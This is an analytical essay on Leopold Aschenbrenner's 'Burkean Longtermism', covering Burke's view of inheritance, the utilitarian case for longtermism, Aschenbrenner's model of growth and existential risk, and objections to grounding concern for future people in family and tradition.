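# Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Burkean Longtermism"

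## Background: Burke, longtermism and Aschenbrenner's early work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher on economic growth, published the short essay "Burkean Longtermism" on his blog, For Our Posterity. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known defenders reach that view by adding up the well-being of everyone who might ever live. Aschenbrenner instead argues for it from ancestry and inheritance, drawing on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom many conservatives regard as the founder of their tradition. He wrote the essay for people who already knew something of Burke and the longtermists.

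### Burke on inheritance and reform

Burke was an Irishman who sat in the British House of Commons from the 1760s. He published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in 1790 as a letter to a gentleman in Paris. The book opens, as *Burke and the French Revolution I* recounts, with an attack on a speech given in London by Richard Price, a Dissenting minister who welcomed the Revolution. Price had said that George III was almost the only lawful king in the world, because he alone owed his crown to the choice of his people. On Price's theory, a government that nobody chose has no right to rule, however well it governs. Burke thought the same theory was influencing events in France and threatened Britain too.

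Burke answered from history that the English gained no right to elect their kings when Parliament replaced James II in 1688, and that if they had ever had one, they gave it up then. Since Magna Carta, he argued, they had claimed their liberties as "an entailed inheritance". An entailed estate passes down a family, and each holder may live off it but may not sell it. Liberties held on those terms need no proof from first principles, and whoever receives them has a duty to pass them on. Burke wrote, "People will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors."

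Aschenbrenner opens his essay with a passage in which Burke agrees that society is a contract. Burke says this partnership joins the living to the dead and to people not yet born, because the aims of science, art and virtue take many generations to reach. He holds that no single generation has the authority to dissolve it.

Burke's case for custom rests on "prejudice", meaning opinions that people hold from upbringing and have never worked out for themselves. He thought each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He also argued that prejudice makes virtue a habit, whereas a man who has to reason his way to the right act may hesitate in an emergency. He saw government as an experimental science that needs more experience than anyone can gather in a lifetime, and he urged "infinite caution" before pulling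 down an institution that had served tolerably for ages. Aschenbrenner takes from this the test of time, the idea that an institution's long survival is evidence that it works, even if nobody can say why. *Burke, Edmund (1729–97)* (Hampsher-Monk, 1998) lists the institutions Burke had in mind as hereditary monarchy, inherited property and corporate bodies such as an established Church.

Burke still allowed for reform. He held that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. In his view, the French had the walls and foundations of "a noble and venerable castle" and could have repaired them, but chose to start from nothing. He insisted that he was denying false claims of right, not "the real rights of men". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Burke*, he lamented in the *Reflections* the degrading and unhealthy work that so many people did,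 but held that such practices belonged to a larger pattern of institutions that did good overall. That position is hard on the people doing the work. Burke's doctrine also provides no rule for distinguishing reform from destruction. He supported the English of 1688 and the American colonists but condemned the French, largely because he saw the first two as claiming rights they had inherited.

Burke disliked settling political questions by counting people. He wrote that the claim that twenty-four million people ought to prevail over two hundred thousand was true if a constitution were "a problem of arithmetic". He mourned that the age of chivalry had given way to one of "sophisters, economists; and calculators".

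### The case for longtermism

The modern argument for longtermism is largely arithmetic and has three premises. The first is that future people count morally, so an injury is no less bad because it happens to someone born in 2150. The second is that there may be a great many future people. The third is that people alive now can affect how those lives go and whether they happen at all. Someone who accepts these premises has reason to put the long-term future among today's moral priorities, though the premises alone do not settle how it ranks against present poverty or disease.

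In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today. They take the far future to begin at some surprisingly distant date, say a century after the decision. Their main thesis, which concerns the value of options, is that in those decisions any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They then outline an argument for a matching thesis about what people ought to do.

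"The Case for Strong Longtermism" tests its claim by comparing spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000. A $100 donation to bednets therefore saves about 0.025 lives. The paper then estimates the expected number of future lives, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. Its table gives 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The figure is 10^36 if humanity spreads across the Milky Way, and higher still if digital minds are possible and count. Using the lowest of these numbers, $100 would match the bednets if it cut the chance of extinction by one part in four thousand trillion.

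The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future people. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 0.01 percent chance of settling the galaxy at full capacity contributes 10^32 lives by itself. This is why longtermists give so much attention to existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

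Greaves and MacAskill made these calculations using a total utilitarian view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. They use this view for convenience and argue that the conclusion also holds under several other views about value and under non-consequentialist ethics. They are less sure that it holds under a different treatment of very small probabilities.

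### Aschenbrenner and his model of growth and risk

Longtermism grew up largely inside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. Aschenbrenner became involved young. He entered Columbia University at 15 and, as Patel notes in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, graduated as valedictorian at 19. In the summer of 2019 he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in September he announced a draft paper in a post on a forum for effective altruists, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, reprinted the abstract in a post on Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk and growth* (2019), and asked readers to put him in touch with the author. After a few emails, Cowen invited him to a conference in Washington that same day. It turned out to be for holders of Cowen's Emergent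 Ventures grants, so Cowen gave him one to make it fair.

The question behind the paper was whether economic growth makes the end of civilisation more likely. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), divided the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption goods, and its technologies bring dangers such as nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. The other produces safety, from pollution control to laboratory protection. He wrote the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, as

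δₜ = δ · Cₜ^ε · Hₜ^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each of them moves the risk. If the economy doubles in size and keeps the same split between the sectors, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner treats the difference ε − β as a measure of how fragile the world is.

Civilisation can survive in the long run only if the annual risk of existential catastrophe falls towards zero, fast enough that its sum over all time stays finite. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the figure Aschenbrenner used for the present day, civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. An economy that stops growing while dangerous technology already exists therefore keeps facing its current risk every year until a catastrophe happens.

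In the model, as people grow richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, so staying alive becomes worth more by comparison. They therefore move workers and then scientists into safety. At first this only slows the rise in risk, but eventually safety grows faster than danger and risk falls, following the inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be near the top of this curve, in a "time of perils", rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on prevention. Faster growth raises the risk for a while but shortens the dangerous period. The people in the model discount the future and give no weight to the growing population, but future generations still benefit because people invest in safety to protect their own lives.

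Whether any of this helps depends on the kind of world we live in, and the paper describes three.

- **Robust** (ε below β). Safety spending is more powerful than consumption is dangerous. Risk falls as the economy grows, even if the share spent on safety never changes.
- **Moderately fragile** (ε somewhat above β). With a fixed share for safety, risk explodes. If society shifts resources to safety as it grows richer, risk can rise and then fall to zero, provided the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.
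- **Doomed** (ε far above β). Danger grows faster than research can contain it, even with nearly everyone working on safety. Catastrophe comes eventually, whatever society does.

Aschenbrenner favored the middle case, though he admitted his evidence was thin. He could find no good data on safety spending, but reasoned that technological risk and the effort to reduce it both seem to have grown over the past century, which suggests that ε exceeds β. He found the doomed case "surprisingly possible", but set it aside partly because the choice would make no difference if nothing could be done.

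Later readers have been interested but cautious. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) highlights the counter-intuitive case for speeding up growth in a model where larger economies are more dangerous, all else equal. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review co-written by Alex Holness-Tofts, found the common objections weak but some less common ones strong enough that the paper should not change anyone's views much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the result but adds that some force, such as a lack of coordination, could stop society from buying the safety it wants. The current version of the paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), makes the broader claim that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

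### The interview and the reading list of 2021

In June 2021 Aschenbrenner gave a long podcast interview and posted a list of what he had been reading. Both share themes with the essay, but it is unclear whether they predate it, because the front page of For Our Posterity lists the essay without a date.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, Yeoh introduced him as a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that published Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Aschenbrenner reasoned about growth and extinction much as they do. An economy that grows at 1 percent a year for a century, instead of 2 percent, ends up a little under three times as rich as it began rather than about seven times. Humanity then reaches the stars somewhat later, but he thought that loss tiny beside the millions of years that extinction would wipe out. He also used expected value to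 choose among his three worlds, reasoning that most of the value at stake lies in the middle one, so people should act as if they live there. He was still unsure about his model. He said that political coordination might not keep pace with faster growth, and that he would not be surprised if the question "went either way".

Aschenbrenner did worry that growth would stop altogether, as in a new Dark Ages, and he thought falling birth rates were the most likely cause. He drew on the economist Chad Jones, who argues that new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers, but the population eventually shrinks if women have fewer than two children on average. Jones calls the outcome an "Empty Planet". Aschenbrenner feared that it would be hard to reverse, because people from small families tend to want small families. He liked the idea of giving new parents a cheque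 for $50,000 but doubted that money would be enough. "Maybe we all need to become Mormons," he said, because he thought people would need a higher calling to accept the sacrifices of parenthood.

Religion also shaped his complaint about effective altruism, which he called "somewhat a defective religion". In his view, it gives people grand aims and then teaches them to keep asking whether they are doing the most effective thing, until some lose the motivation to do anything. He also found it "surprisingly anti-natal" and thought it would have to encourage people to have children if it were to spread as a faith. He still sympathised with the movement, telling Yeoh that it was right about where an extra donation does most good, and he criticised American drug regulators for not making expected-value calculations during the pandemic.

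When discussing his vegetarianism, Aschenbrenner said he had become "almost to an extent too total utilitarian". If people stopped eating meat, most farm animals would never exist, and on the total view a cow whose life is just worth living adds value to the world. He was no longer sure that he would give up meat if he were deciding afresh. The remark shows how far he had followed the theory, perhaps with some unease, rather than that he was backing away from it. He was not talking about future generations.

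Aschenbrenner showed a more open interest in tradition in his reading list, *What I've Been Reading (June 2021)*. He wrote that he had grown up in a totally secular household and that religion was probably the most important force he understood least. He suggested thinking of religious texts as having a very low discount rate, since little else from two thousand years ago still matters so much. Mormons seemed to him "especially longtermist" because they marry "for time and all eternity" and have many children, and he guessed that tracing their ancestors gave them a better feel for the long arc of time. That guess is close to Burke's sentence about ancestors and posterity, though the list does not mention Burke.

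He had also reread Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*, which defends human rights and sustained economic growth, arguing that the gains from growth compound over a very long future. In the passage he copied out, Cowen argues that we have reason to look deep into the future, but that abstract reasoning over such spans rarely motivates anyone, and the attitude that does is closer to faith.

Aschenbrenner had a technical doubt about the compounding. In the best models of growth, a good policy makes a country richer once but does not permanently raise its growth rate, so the gain does not compound. Cowen's answer is that rival models, in which policy does permanently raise the growth rate, have some chance of being right, and that this chance is enough to justify the argument for growth in expected value. Aschenbrenner thought this a good reply, then relayed a question from the blogger Applied Divinity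 Studies. Cowen estimates that humanity has about 700 more years. If a small probability can justify prioritizing growth, why doesn't the small probability of a far longer future justify putting existential risk first?

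## What the essay argues

Applied Divinity Studies, the blogger who raised that question about Cowen's book, was one of four people Aschenbrenner thanked for comments on drafts of "Burkean Longtermism". The published page has no date, but in March 2023 the journalist Richard Fisher wrote in *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* that Aschenbrenner had proposed the idea "a couple of years ago". That places the essay in about 2021, the year of the interview and the reading list.

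The argument runs a little over a thousand words and is followed by a longer appendix of Burke quotations. Aschenbrenner begins with his friends, "hardcore" longtermists who think about quintillions of people living around the galaxy a billion years from now. He sympathizes strongly with their view, but he thinks many smart people have settled, without announcing it, on a related view that differs in substance, and he wants to give it a name. Cowen is the only one of these people he identifies.

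### The seven propositions

The first proposition is that we ought to care deeply about the distant future. Aschenbrenner wants this care to start from a feel for "the long arc of time", a phrase he also used about the Mormons. He rejects starting from the principle that people matter equally regardless of place and time, which he calls a "social-justice-style" appeal to ever-expanding moral circles. People get a feel for the long arc of time, he says, from things like a great-grandmother's stories about the Second World War. It leads them to ask what we will hand on to our children, their children and the generation after that, and so to see future people as somebody's descendants.

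People who think about what they will pass on are likely to notice what they inherited. This leads to the essay's second proposition, that people should appreciate past progress and, above all, have a strong "prior" in favor of inherited habits, mores and institutions. In statistics, a prior is how likely you think something is before you look at new evidence. A clever argument against an old custom therefore has to outweigh a strong presumption in the custom's favor. "Tradition is smarter than you," Aschenbrenner writes, though he does not specify how strong the prior should be.

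The third proposition is that we should take epistemic humility, meaning modesty about what we can know, extremely seriously. Aschenbrenner quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.: "time has upset many fighting faiths". Many of our forebears' most fervent beliefs failed the test of time and many of ours will too, so we should be skeptical of any specific view derived from pure reason. This is in slight tension with the second proposition, because the same forebears supplied both the institutions we are to trust and the beliefs that turned out wrong. Aschenbrenner seems to give the benefit of the doubt to practices that have lasted but not to doctrines, however fervently people hold them.

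If some of our beliefs are wrong and we can't tell which, we need ways of finding out. In the fourth proposition, a single sentence, Aschenbrenner puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, adaptation". Holmes took the same step in a 1919 dissent defending people who had handed out anti-war leaflets, where he went from his line about fighting faiths to an argument for free trade in ideas. Burke also believed in correction, but a slower kind. In a passage from the appendix, he compares an old constitution to a ship whose crew find their errors of reckoning and sail on. Aschenbrenner adds competition, with several ships trying different routes.

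The fifth proposition warns against "radical inside-view schemes to positively steer the long-run future". An inside view is a forecast or plan based on one's own model of a case rather than on how similar cases have turned out. Aschenbrenner objects that the consequences of our actions are too uncertain for such plans. He imagines a longtermist in the Middle Ages whose plan would appal us, and expects future generations to think the same of ours. The words "radical" and "positively" limit his objection to attempts to choose a particular future for humanity, so it still allows efforts to prevent disasters.

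The sixth proposition is that the historical record should guide us. On this view, which Aschenbrenner calls a "historicist perspective", we should prize the forces that have done good over long stretches of the past, such as economic growth, and guard against the threats that have always troubled humanity, such as "wars and plagues and tyranny". He quotes Burke's remark that history draws "the materials of future wisdom" from past errors. This fits the humility of the third proposition fairly well, since people with very different beliefs can agree that plagues are bad without a theory of the ideal future.

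The last proposition is that we need a keen sense of how fragile civilization is. "Barbarism and depravity lurk not far below the veneer of modernity," Aschenbrenner writes. The danger here comes from people, whereas in his growth paper a fragile world was one in which dangerous technology outpaced safety spending. A passage from Burke in the appendix develops this idea further than the essay does. Burke blames most of history's miseries on pride, avarice, revenge and other vices, and says that religion, laws and rights only serve as their pretexts. If Burke is right, modern institutions may not have eliminated these vices, which is another reason to be careful with the institutions that hold them in check.

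### Priorities

Aschenbrenner gives Cowen's attachment to economic growth and human rights as perhaps the "canonical example" of the view in practice, but he would worry less about whether growth is 2 percent or 2.1 percent than about whether it continues at all. Over a century, the extra tenth of a point turns a roughly sevenfold increase into an eightfold one, while zero growth leaves the economy the same size. He adds that stagnation has arguably been the historical norm. He told Yeoh that it might also be harder to escape now, because people who are already comfortable have less reason to try.

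The essay does not discuss human rights further. This is a gap, because the appendix includes a long attack by Burke on people who use "the rights of men" to override every precedent and charter. Burke's distinction between false and real rights might reconcile him with Cowen, but Aschenbrenner does not try to reconcile them.

Aschenbrenner shares the longtermists' concern with pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, but he writes that these issues "might be less totalizing" for a Burkean, who might also be more hopeful that progress will overcome them. He may have been thinking of examples like those he gave in the Yeoh interview, where he credited mRNA vaccines more than social distancing with conquering Covid and imagined a world in which nuclear weapons cost only $10,000 and radiation monitors on every street corner guarded against them. He still thought people underrated nuclear war.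 In his reading list, he recommended a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear planning before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. He learned from it that the Soviets had placed tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the missile crisis and authorized local commanders to use them, which the United States discovered only in 1992.

The essay then lists three further concerns, beginning with authoritarian China. Aschenbrenner writes that totalitarianism came close to enveloping the world twice in the twentieth century, first with Nazism and then with Stalinism, and that we may well face such a challenge again. This applies the sixth proposition, treating tyranny as the old threat and China as its latest form. He offers no evidence about China itself, so his case rests entirely on the historical comparison. In the interview he was more worried about war, and thought "a World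 War three style event" quite plausible within a few decades.

Aschenbrenner next turns to falling birth rates. He repeats his economic worry about them but thinks something more fundamental may be at stake: "Our sterility threatens the intergenerational compact itself." He expects that an aging society with few children will not care much about the long run. He wonders whether we should be more concerned that so many world leaders have no children, and says such considerations should make us somewhat uneasy about secularization. Of the essay's priorities, the concern about birth rates depends most on the first proposition. If people learn to care about the future through their own descendants, people without descendants lack the main way of learning to care. The essay gives no evidence that childless people or leaders care less.

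Aschenbrenner told Yeoh in an interview why he thought the matter urgent. In Chad Jones's work on population decline, he said, even an ideal planner who waits too long to encourage births will eventually do best to let the population shrink. By then so few people remain that each would have to put too much effort into research to produce the next increment of growth. He attributed the decline itself to a shift in values. He said people used to have children because God wanted them to, and now have them for their own enjoyment, which gives them a reason to have only one.

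The third concern is religious liberty, which follows from the fourth proposition. Aschenbrenner worries that the world's cultures are growing more alike, leaving fewer chances to discover that a prevailing view is mistaken. He therefore values American religious freedom, which lets religious groups live in "parallel societies" and try out "truly different ways of life". He says European governments try to break such societies up, for instance by forcing everyone into secular public schools. He overstates the contrast when he says that no other country allows this. Hutterites live in communal colonies across western Canada, and Germany makes children attend school but lets churches run their own schools.

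Some of this probably comes from experience. He told Yeoh that he had to leave Germany because Germans "really, really, really hate anyone that deviates from the norm". He made a milder version of this complaint about effective altruism, where he saw "almost too many people marching in lockstep". He said the movement had already changed its priorities once, from donations with measurable effects to existential risk, and should be humble enough to fund some weird projects in case it was wrong again.

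Aschenbrenner wants diversity mainly because it lets a society learn, whereas Burke valued it as a check on rash decisions. In the appendix, Burke praises the "opposed and conflicting interests" of an old constitution because they force people to compromise. He also defended an established Church, which is hard to reconcile with a free market in ways of life.

### Patience and conservatism

After setting out his priorities, Aschenbrenner describes what he calls the "irony of longtermism". Many longtermists want to protect a future billions of years long, but their concern with existential risk leads them to become "extremely focused on the short-term", for example on making sure that AI goes well. Aschenbrenner does not say where their reasoning goes wrong, only that his own view shows the potential for "a more patient longtermism". This would presumably put more effort into growth, families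 and institutions, whose benefits build up over generations.

Aschenbrenner's view of AI in 2021 made patience easier. He told Benjamin Yeoh that society underrated AI's dangers but that the effective altruists he talked to probably overrated them. He thought a human-level language model was plausible within five to ten years, and expected it to change the world about as much as the internet had, without the sudden break in history that others predicted. He stressed his uncertainty and still counted AI among the top things to worry about. In his blog post *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, he summarized this view by writing that AI "might be less transformative than some think".

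Aschenbrenner also makes a large concession when he writes, "In some ways of course, what I have outlined is just … conservatism." For readers who think so, he restates his argument as the claim that longtermism has so far been "steeped in progressive sensibilities" and would be better off if it took conservative ones seriously too. This claim is much more modest than the seven propositions. A utilitarian could accept it without giving up any premises, simply by listening to conservatives about what tends to go wrong. Aschenbrenner then reminds readers that Burke allowed for reform, and names the test of time as the core of Burke's conservatism.

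### Family memory and the blog's title

The great-grandmother in the first proposition is Aschenbrenner's own. She was born in Germany in 1934 and, by his account, witnessed the firebombing of Dresden. In the interview he said she was just outside the city. She told him about hunger after the war, about her father's decade as a prisoner in Siberia, and about poverty and persecution in communist East Germany. Soon after the Berlin Wall fell, her granddaughter married a West German. Their son, Aschenbrenner, went to America, "a place to her that is more mythical than real". He thinks she may live to see a great-great-grandchild. He asks what his own lifetime will bring, and what his great-grandchildren's will.

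In her story, the future extends about as far as a family's memory of the past, roughly a century in each direction. Fisher arrived at a similar span by thinking about a daughter born in 2013, who has a good chance of living to 2100 and whose children might reach 2150. Both Fisher and Aschenbrenner find it easier to care about people they can connect to through a chain of relatives. Aschenbrenner does not explain how this concern would extend a billion years into the future.

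The family history is vivid evidence that civilization is fragile. Aschenbrenner told Yeoh that it is valuable to have a sense of "just how bad things can get", and that growing up with such stories partly explained his interest in existential risk and his fear of war with China. The history is much weaker evidence for the essay's claim that tradition is smarter than you, because his great-grandmother, who lived under two dictatorships, mostly passed down a warning.

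The blog's name, For Our Posterity, ties these themes together. On its home page, Aschenbrenner says he hopes "to secure the blessings of liberty for our posterity". He adapts the preamble to the US Constitution, whose framers wanted to secure those blessings "to ourselves and our Posterity", but omits "ourselves". The blog already had its name when Yeoh introduced him in 2021, but the current home page dates from after he had worked at an AI company, so it cannot prove what he meant when he chose the name.

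Aschenbrenner uses "posterity" to mean both a person's own descendants and later generations in general. The word appears again under the essay's title, in a quotation from Burke about people who never look back to their ancestors, and in the first proposition, where Aschenbrenner explains it as "our own children and children's children and their children". The preamble is about a nation and the first proposition is about a family, and by the end of the essay "our civilization" is "an intergenerational enterprise". He does not say whose posterity comes first if their interests conflict. The inheritance is also not strictly his by birth, since he is German and took his liberties from an American document and his philosophy from Burke, an Irishman in the British Parliament.

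Aschenbrenner also asks less of his readers than Burke does. Burke thought that the living hold their liberties on terms set by their forefathers, and he recommended acting "as if in the presence of canonized forefathers". Aschenbrenner quotes that passage in the appendix, and he quotes Burke's partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn twice. In his own voice, however, he speaks of "appreciation for that which we have inherited". He never argues that we owe the dead anything, or that we would wrong them by throwing away what they left us. He doesn't offer a theory of stewardship either, since he doesn't specify what we hold in trust, for whom, or how much of it we may use up. Fisher, not Aschenbrenner, writes of "stewardship" and a "duty to posterity", and quotes John Stuart Mill telling Parliament in 1866 that the world is "lent to us, not given". Aschenbrenner closes by hoping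 only that more people "will take seriously the long arc of time".

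## How it differs from utilitarian longtermism, and whether the differences hold up

Burkean and utilitarian longtermism may differ on why future people matter, how far ahead to care about them, what counts as evidence about the future, and what to do first.

### Descent and equal concern

The appeal to ever-expanding moral circles is clearest in *What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill published in 2022, probably about a year after the essay. MacAskill points out that future people cannot vote, lobby or bargain with us. He compares longtermism to the civil rights and women's suffrage movements, which won recognition for people society had shut out, and wants to extend the same ideals to people not yet born.

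The comparison is weak in one respect, because future generations can't demand their own inclusion as suffragists and civil rights marchers did. *Our Posterity* (2026) observes that the excluded drove every earlier expansion of who counts among the American "People". Here the living have to accept the obligation without anyone pressing them to. That helps Aschenbrenner's case, because the motive then has to come from something the living already feel, and most people care about their children.

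Descent may explain why many of us care about the future, but it is a poor guide to who deserves that care. Suppose a childless man buries a drum of poison that will leak into a town's water in 150 years. He wrongs the people who drink it, whoever their ancestors were, and he does no less wrong than a father of four who buries the same drum.

A Burkean could reply that the inheritance belongs to a society rather than a bloodline. In *A Partnership for the Ages* (2023), the philosopher Richard Dees works out what Burke's partnership would then require. The first obstacle is an objection from Thomas Paine, who asked in his 1791 reply to Burke what obligation could exist between "two nonentities", one dead and the other not yet born. Dees replies that future people will have interests once they exist. Even Thomas Jefferson, Paine's ally against tradition, held that the earth belongs to the living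 only "in usufruct", meaning they may use it but must not damage it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* raises a related difficulty. People who are never alive at the same time can't cooperate or exchange anything, so justice may seem not to apply between them. Dees answers that reciprocity requires only consistency, not an exchange, which means that no generation should impose on another an obligation it would not accept itself. If we think earlier generations should have left us a decent world where they could, we owe the same to later ones. Dees adds that we should leave the world somewhat better than we found it, if we can, to make up for the resources we use up.

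These duties are owed mostly to future generations. Dees thinks the dead have interests too, since we would wrong a grandmother if we ignored her wish to be buried beside her husband of 55 years. But in Dees's view we owe their traditions only a fair hearing: we should consider what we would lose by abandoning them, and may then do so. Anything stricter would let the dead run the lives of the living. A fair hearing is much weaker than the essay's strong prior in favor of inherited habits. Dees also concedes that one might derive the same duties without mentioning a partnership. On this account the duties rest mainly on fairness between generations, which is close to the equal concern that Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid.

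MacAskill leaves more room for special ties than the phrase "regardless of place and time" implies. He accepts that people may give extra weight to their family and fellow citizens, and denies that present and future interests must always count equally. He also suggests that what we have received from past generations may give us a reason to benefit later ones.

Longtermists had drawn on Burke before Aschenbrenner did. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by a co-founder of effective altruism, is dedicated to the hundred billion people who came before us, as well as to the living and the trillions to come. Its second chapter quotes the passage from Burke about the living, the dead and the unborn that Aschenbrenner uses as his epigraph. Ord takes it to suggest that we have duties to our grandparents as well as our grandchildren. He argues that earlier generations began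 projects they could not finish, such as ending war and building a just society, and that we would betray them by letting humanity die out. We would also lose any chance to make amends for past wrongs. Ord recalls that after his daughter was born, he thanked his parents and apologized that he could never repay them, and they told him that people pass it on instead.

Ord therefore goes further than Aschenbrenner on what we owe the dead. But he offers these obligations as supporting reasons, and says he is most convinced by reasons that concern the present and the future. He also leaves out Burke's distrust of abstract reasoning. Aschenbrenner's essay was new in bringing that distrust into longtermism and in trying to replace equal concern, which Ord had only added to.

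Equal concern can even lead to respect for tradition. An undated essay, *What We Owe the Past*, counts past people the way longtermists count future people. It strengthens the case for conservatism by pointing out that past people were about as intelligent as we are and that there were far more of them.

### How far concern reaches

It matters a great deal whether concern extends beyond the century or so that family ties cover, as a small calculation shows. The figures are illustrative, not from the essay.

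Suppose that 10,000 generations of equal size and welfare will follow ours unless humanity soon goes extinct, and that some policy would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If every generation counts equally, the policy is worth 0.001 × 10,000, or ten generations' welfare. Now suppose that concern falls by 10 percent with each generation, so that our children's generation has a weight of 0.9, our grandchildren's 0.81, and so on. The weights add up to

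0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … ≈ 9

The whole future now weighs as much as nine generations, with just over half of that weight on the next seven. The policy is worth 0.009 of a generation. For a generation of eight billion people, that is the welfare of 72 million lives, so this Burkean would still spend a good deal on the policy.

A steady decline of this kind is hard to defend. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener considers Andreas Mogensen's idea that a generation might owe more to its near descendants than to its remote ones because it is more closely related to them. Riedener objects that we are always at least as closely related to our descendants as to a complete stranger alive today, and that we should care considerably about strangers. Kinship can give us reason to care about some people more than we care about strangers, but it gives us no reason to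 care about anyone less. Adding this minimum level of concern to the example changes the result.

| How concern changes with distance | Weight of the whole future, in generations | Value of the policy, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 10,000 | 10 |
| Falls 10% per generation | 9 | 0.009 |
| Falls 10% per generation, but never below 1% | about 108 | about 0.11 |
| Falls 10% per generation, but never below 10% | about 1,006 | about 1 |

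If the weight given to each future person has a floor, most of the total weight goes back to people in the remote future, and in the larger longtermist scenarios almost all of it would. Riedener notes that there could be so many future people that they would still dominate our decisions if we counted each of them a hundred thousand times less.

If kinship is measured strictly by shared genes, a person's total kinship with each generation of descendants might not fade at all. A woman with two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren shares about half her genes with each child, a quarter with each grandchild and an eighth with each great-grandchild, so the total is the same for each generation. But people don't feel kinship this way, and Aschenbrenner relies on what people feel.

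A better Burkean reply is that we don't have to care about distant generations directly. If each generation looks after what it passes on and teaches the next to do the same, the ten-thousandth generation will get its inheritance from the one before it. This works well for extinction, which would kill our own children too, but less well for harms that build slowly. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that most of the carbon dioxide we emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20 to 35 percent can stay for thousands of years longer. If each generation considers only its children and grandchildren, each may find it reasonable to leave that problem for later.

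Riedener has another argument that could help Aschenbrenner more, because it gives us reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers today. Life in a million years will probably be so different that we can't appreciate what will make it good. Riedener imagines "schmusic", performances in which people with a sense for magnetic fields enjoy magnets moving around them. Riedener calls working to promote such things inauthentic, a bit like praising a soup without tasting it. We also get less meaning from benefits that we cause by accident or from a great distance. A sperm donor, for example, has less claim to find meaning in the child's good life than the mother who raised her.

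This argument depends on two assumptions that Riedener admits are controversial. One is that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship and achievement. If it consisted only of pleasure, we could appreciate it at any distance. The other is that future lives will be radically unlike ours. A Burkean might dispute the second, since the point of handing down a tradition is to keep later generations recognizable. But few traditions have lasted even a few thousand years. If Riedener is right, our remote descendants will be as strange to us as anyone else's, and the sense of family that the essay relies on won't extend to them.

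Burke's partnership runs into a similar limit once it becomes a partnership between citizens. Dees confines it to national societies and observes that modern Italy has only a casual relationship to ancient Rome. Burke avoided this limit by treating each state's contract as only a clause in "the great primeval contract of eternal society", which joins the visible world to the invisible one and can last forever because it is under God. Aschenbrenner opens the essay with this passage but makes no argument from God, so he can't extend the partnership indefinitely on the same grounds.

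He could also refuse to calculate. Burke thought that counting heads was the wrong way to settle a constitution, and a Burkean might say the same about counting generations. That position is coherent, but anyone with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on vaccines and how much on families, and they can't work out those amounts from a sense of the long arc of time.

A longtermist can adopt a shorter horizon without giving up equal concern. Schmidt and Barrett call a view like Cowen's "medium longtermism" because it concentrates on the next few thousand years, on the grounds that humanity probably won't last much longer. Someone who holds this view can value a person in the year 5000 as much as a neighbor but doubt that many people will be alive in the year 500,000. Cowen, Aschenbrenner's "canonical example" of a Burkean longtermist, may therefore differ from hardcore longtermists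 mainly in how long he expects humanity to survive.

### Tradition and forecasting

The essay's best argument against grand plans is its example of a medieval longtermist, who might have concluded that the best thing to do was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He would have been sincere and done terrible harm. But the example fits poorly with a defense of tradition. Christianity was the inherited faith of medieval Europe and had already lasted for centuries, so he went wrong at least partly by trusting what his ancestors had passed down. A more cautious man who distrusted all schemes and kept to custom would have hurt fewer people, but he would also have defended serfdom and the punishment of heretics, since both were old customs.

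The example does count against using force for a belief that might be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that old beliefs are more likely to be right.

Long survival is weak evidence of an institution's quality when the institution can keep itself going without being good. Schmidt and Barrett describe how, in some countries, a small group that profits from extracting wealth gains political power and uses it to protect the arrangement, which makes the group richer still. Many former colonies still struggle with bad institutions that their colonizers installed. Burke would reply that he judged old establishments by their effects, and in a passage from the appendix he asks whether the people are "happy, united, wealthy, and powerful". This is a sensible test of results, but a utilitarian could apply it just as well to a new institution.

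Dees denies that traditions with bad values deserve any respect and gives the Confederacy as an example. Dees had an ancestor in the 35th Texas Cavalry and concludes from his example that we shouldn't carry on a tradition just because it is ours. Dees also argues that, since Confederate soldiers believed so passionately in an immoral cause, we should suspect that some of our own convictions are as bad. This is the same humility as in Aschenbrenner's third proposition, but here it weakens the case for deferring to ancestors.

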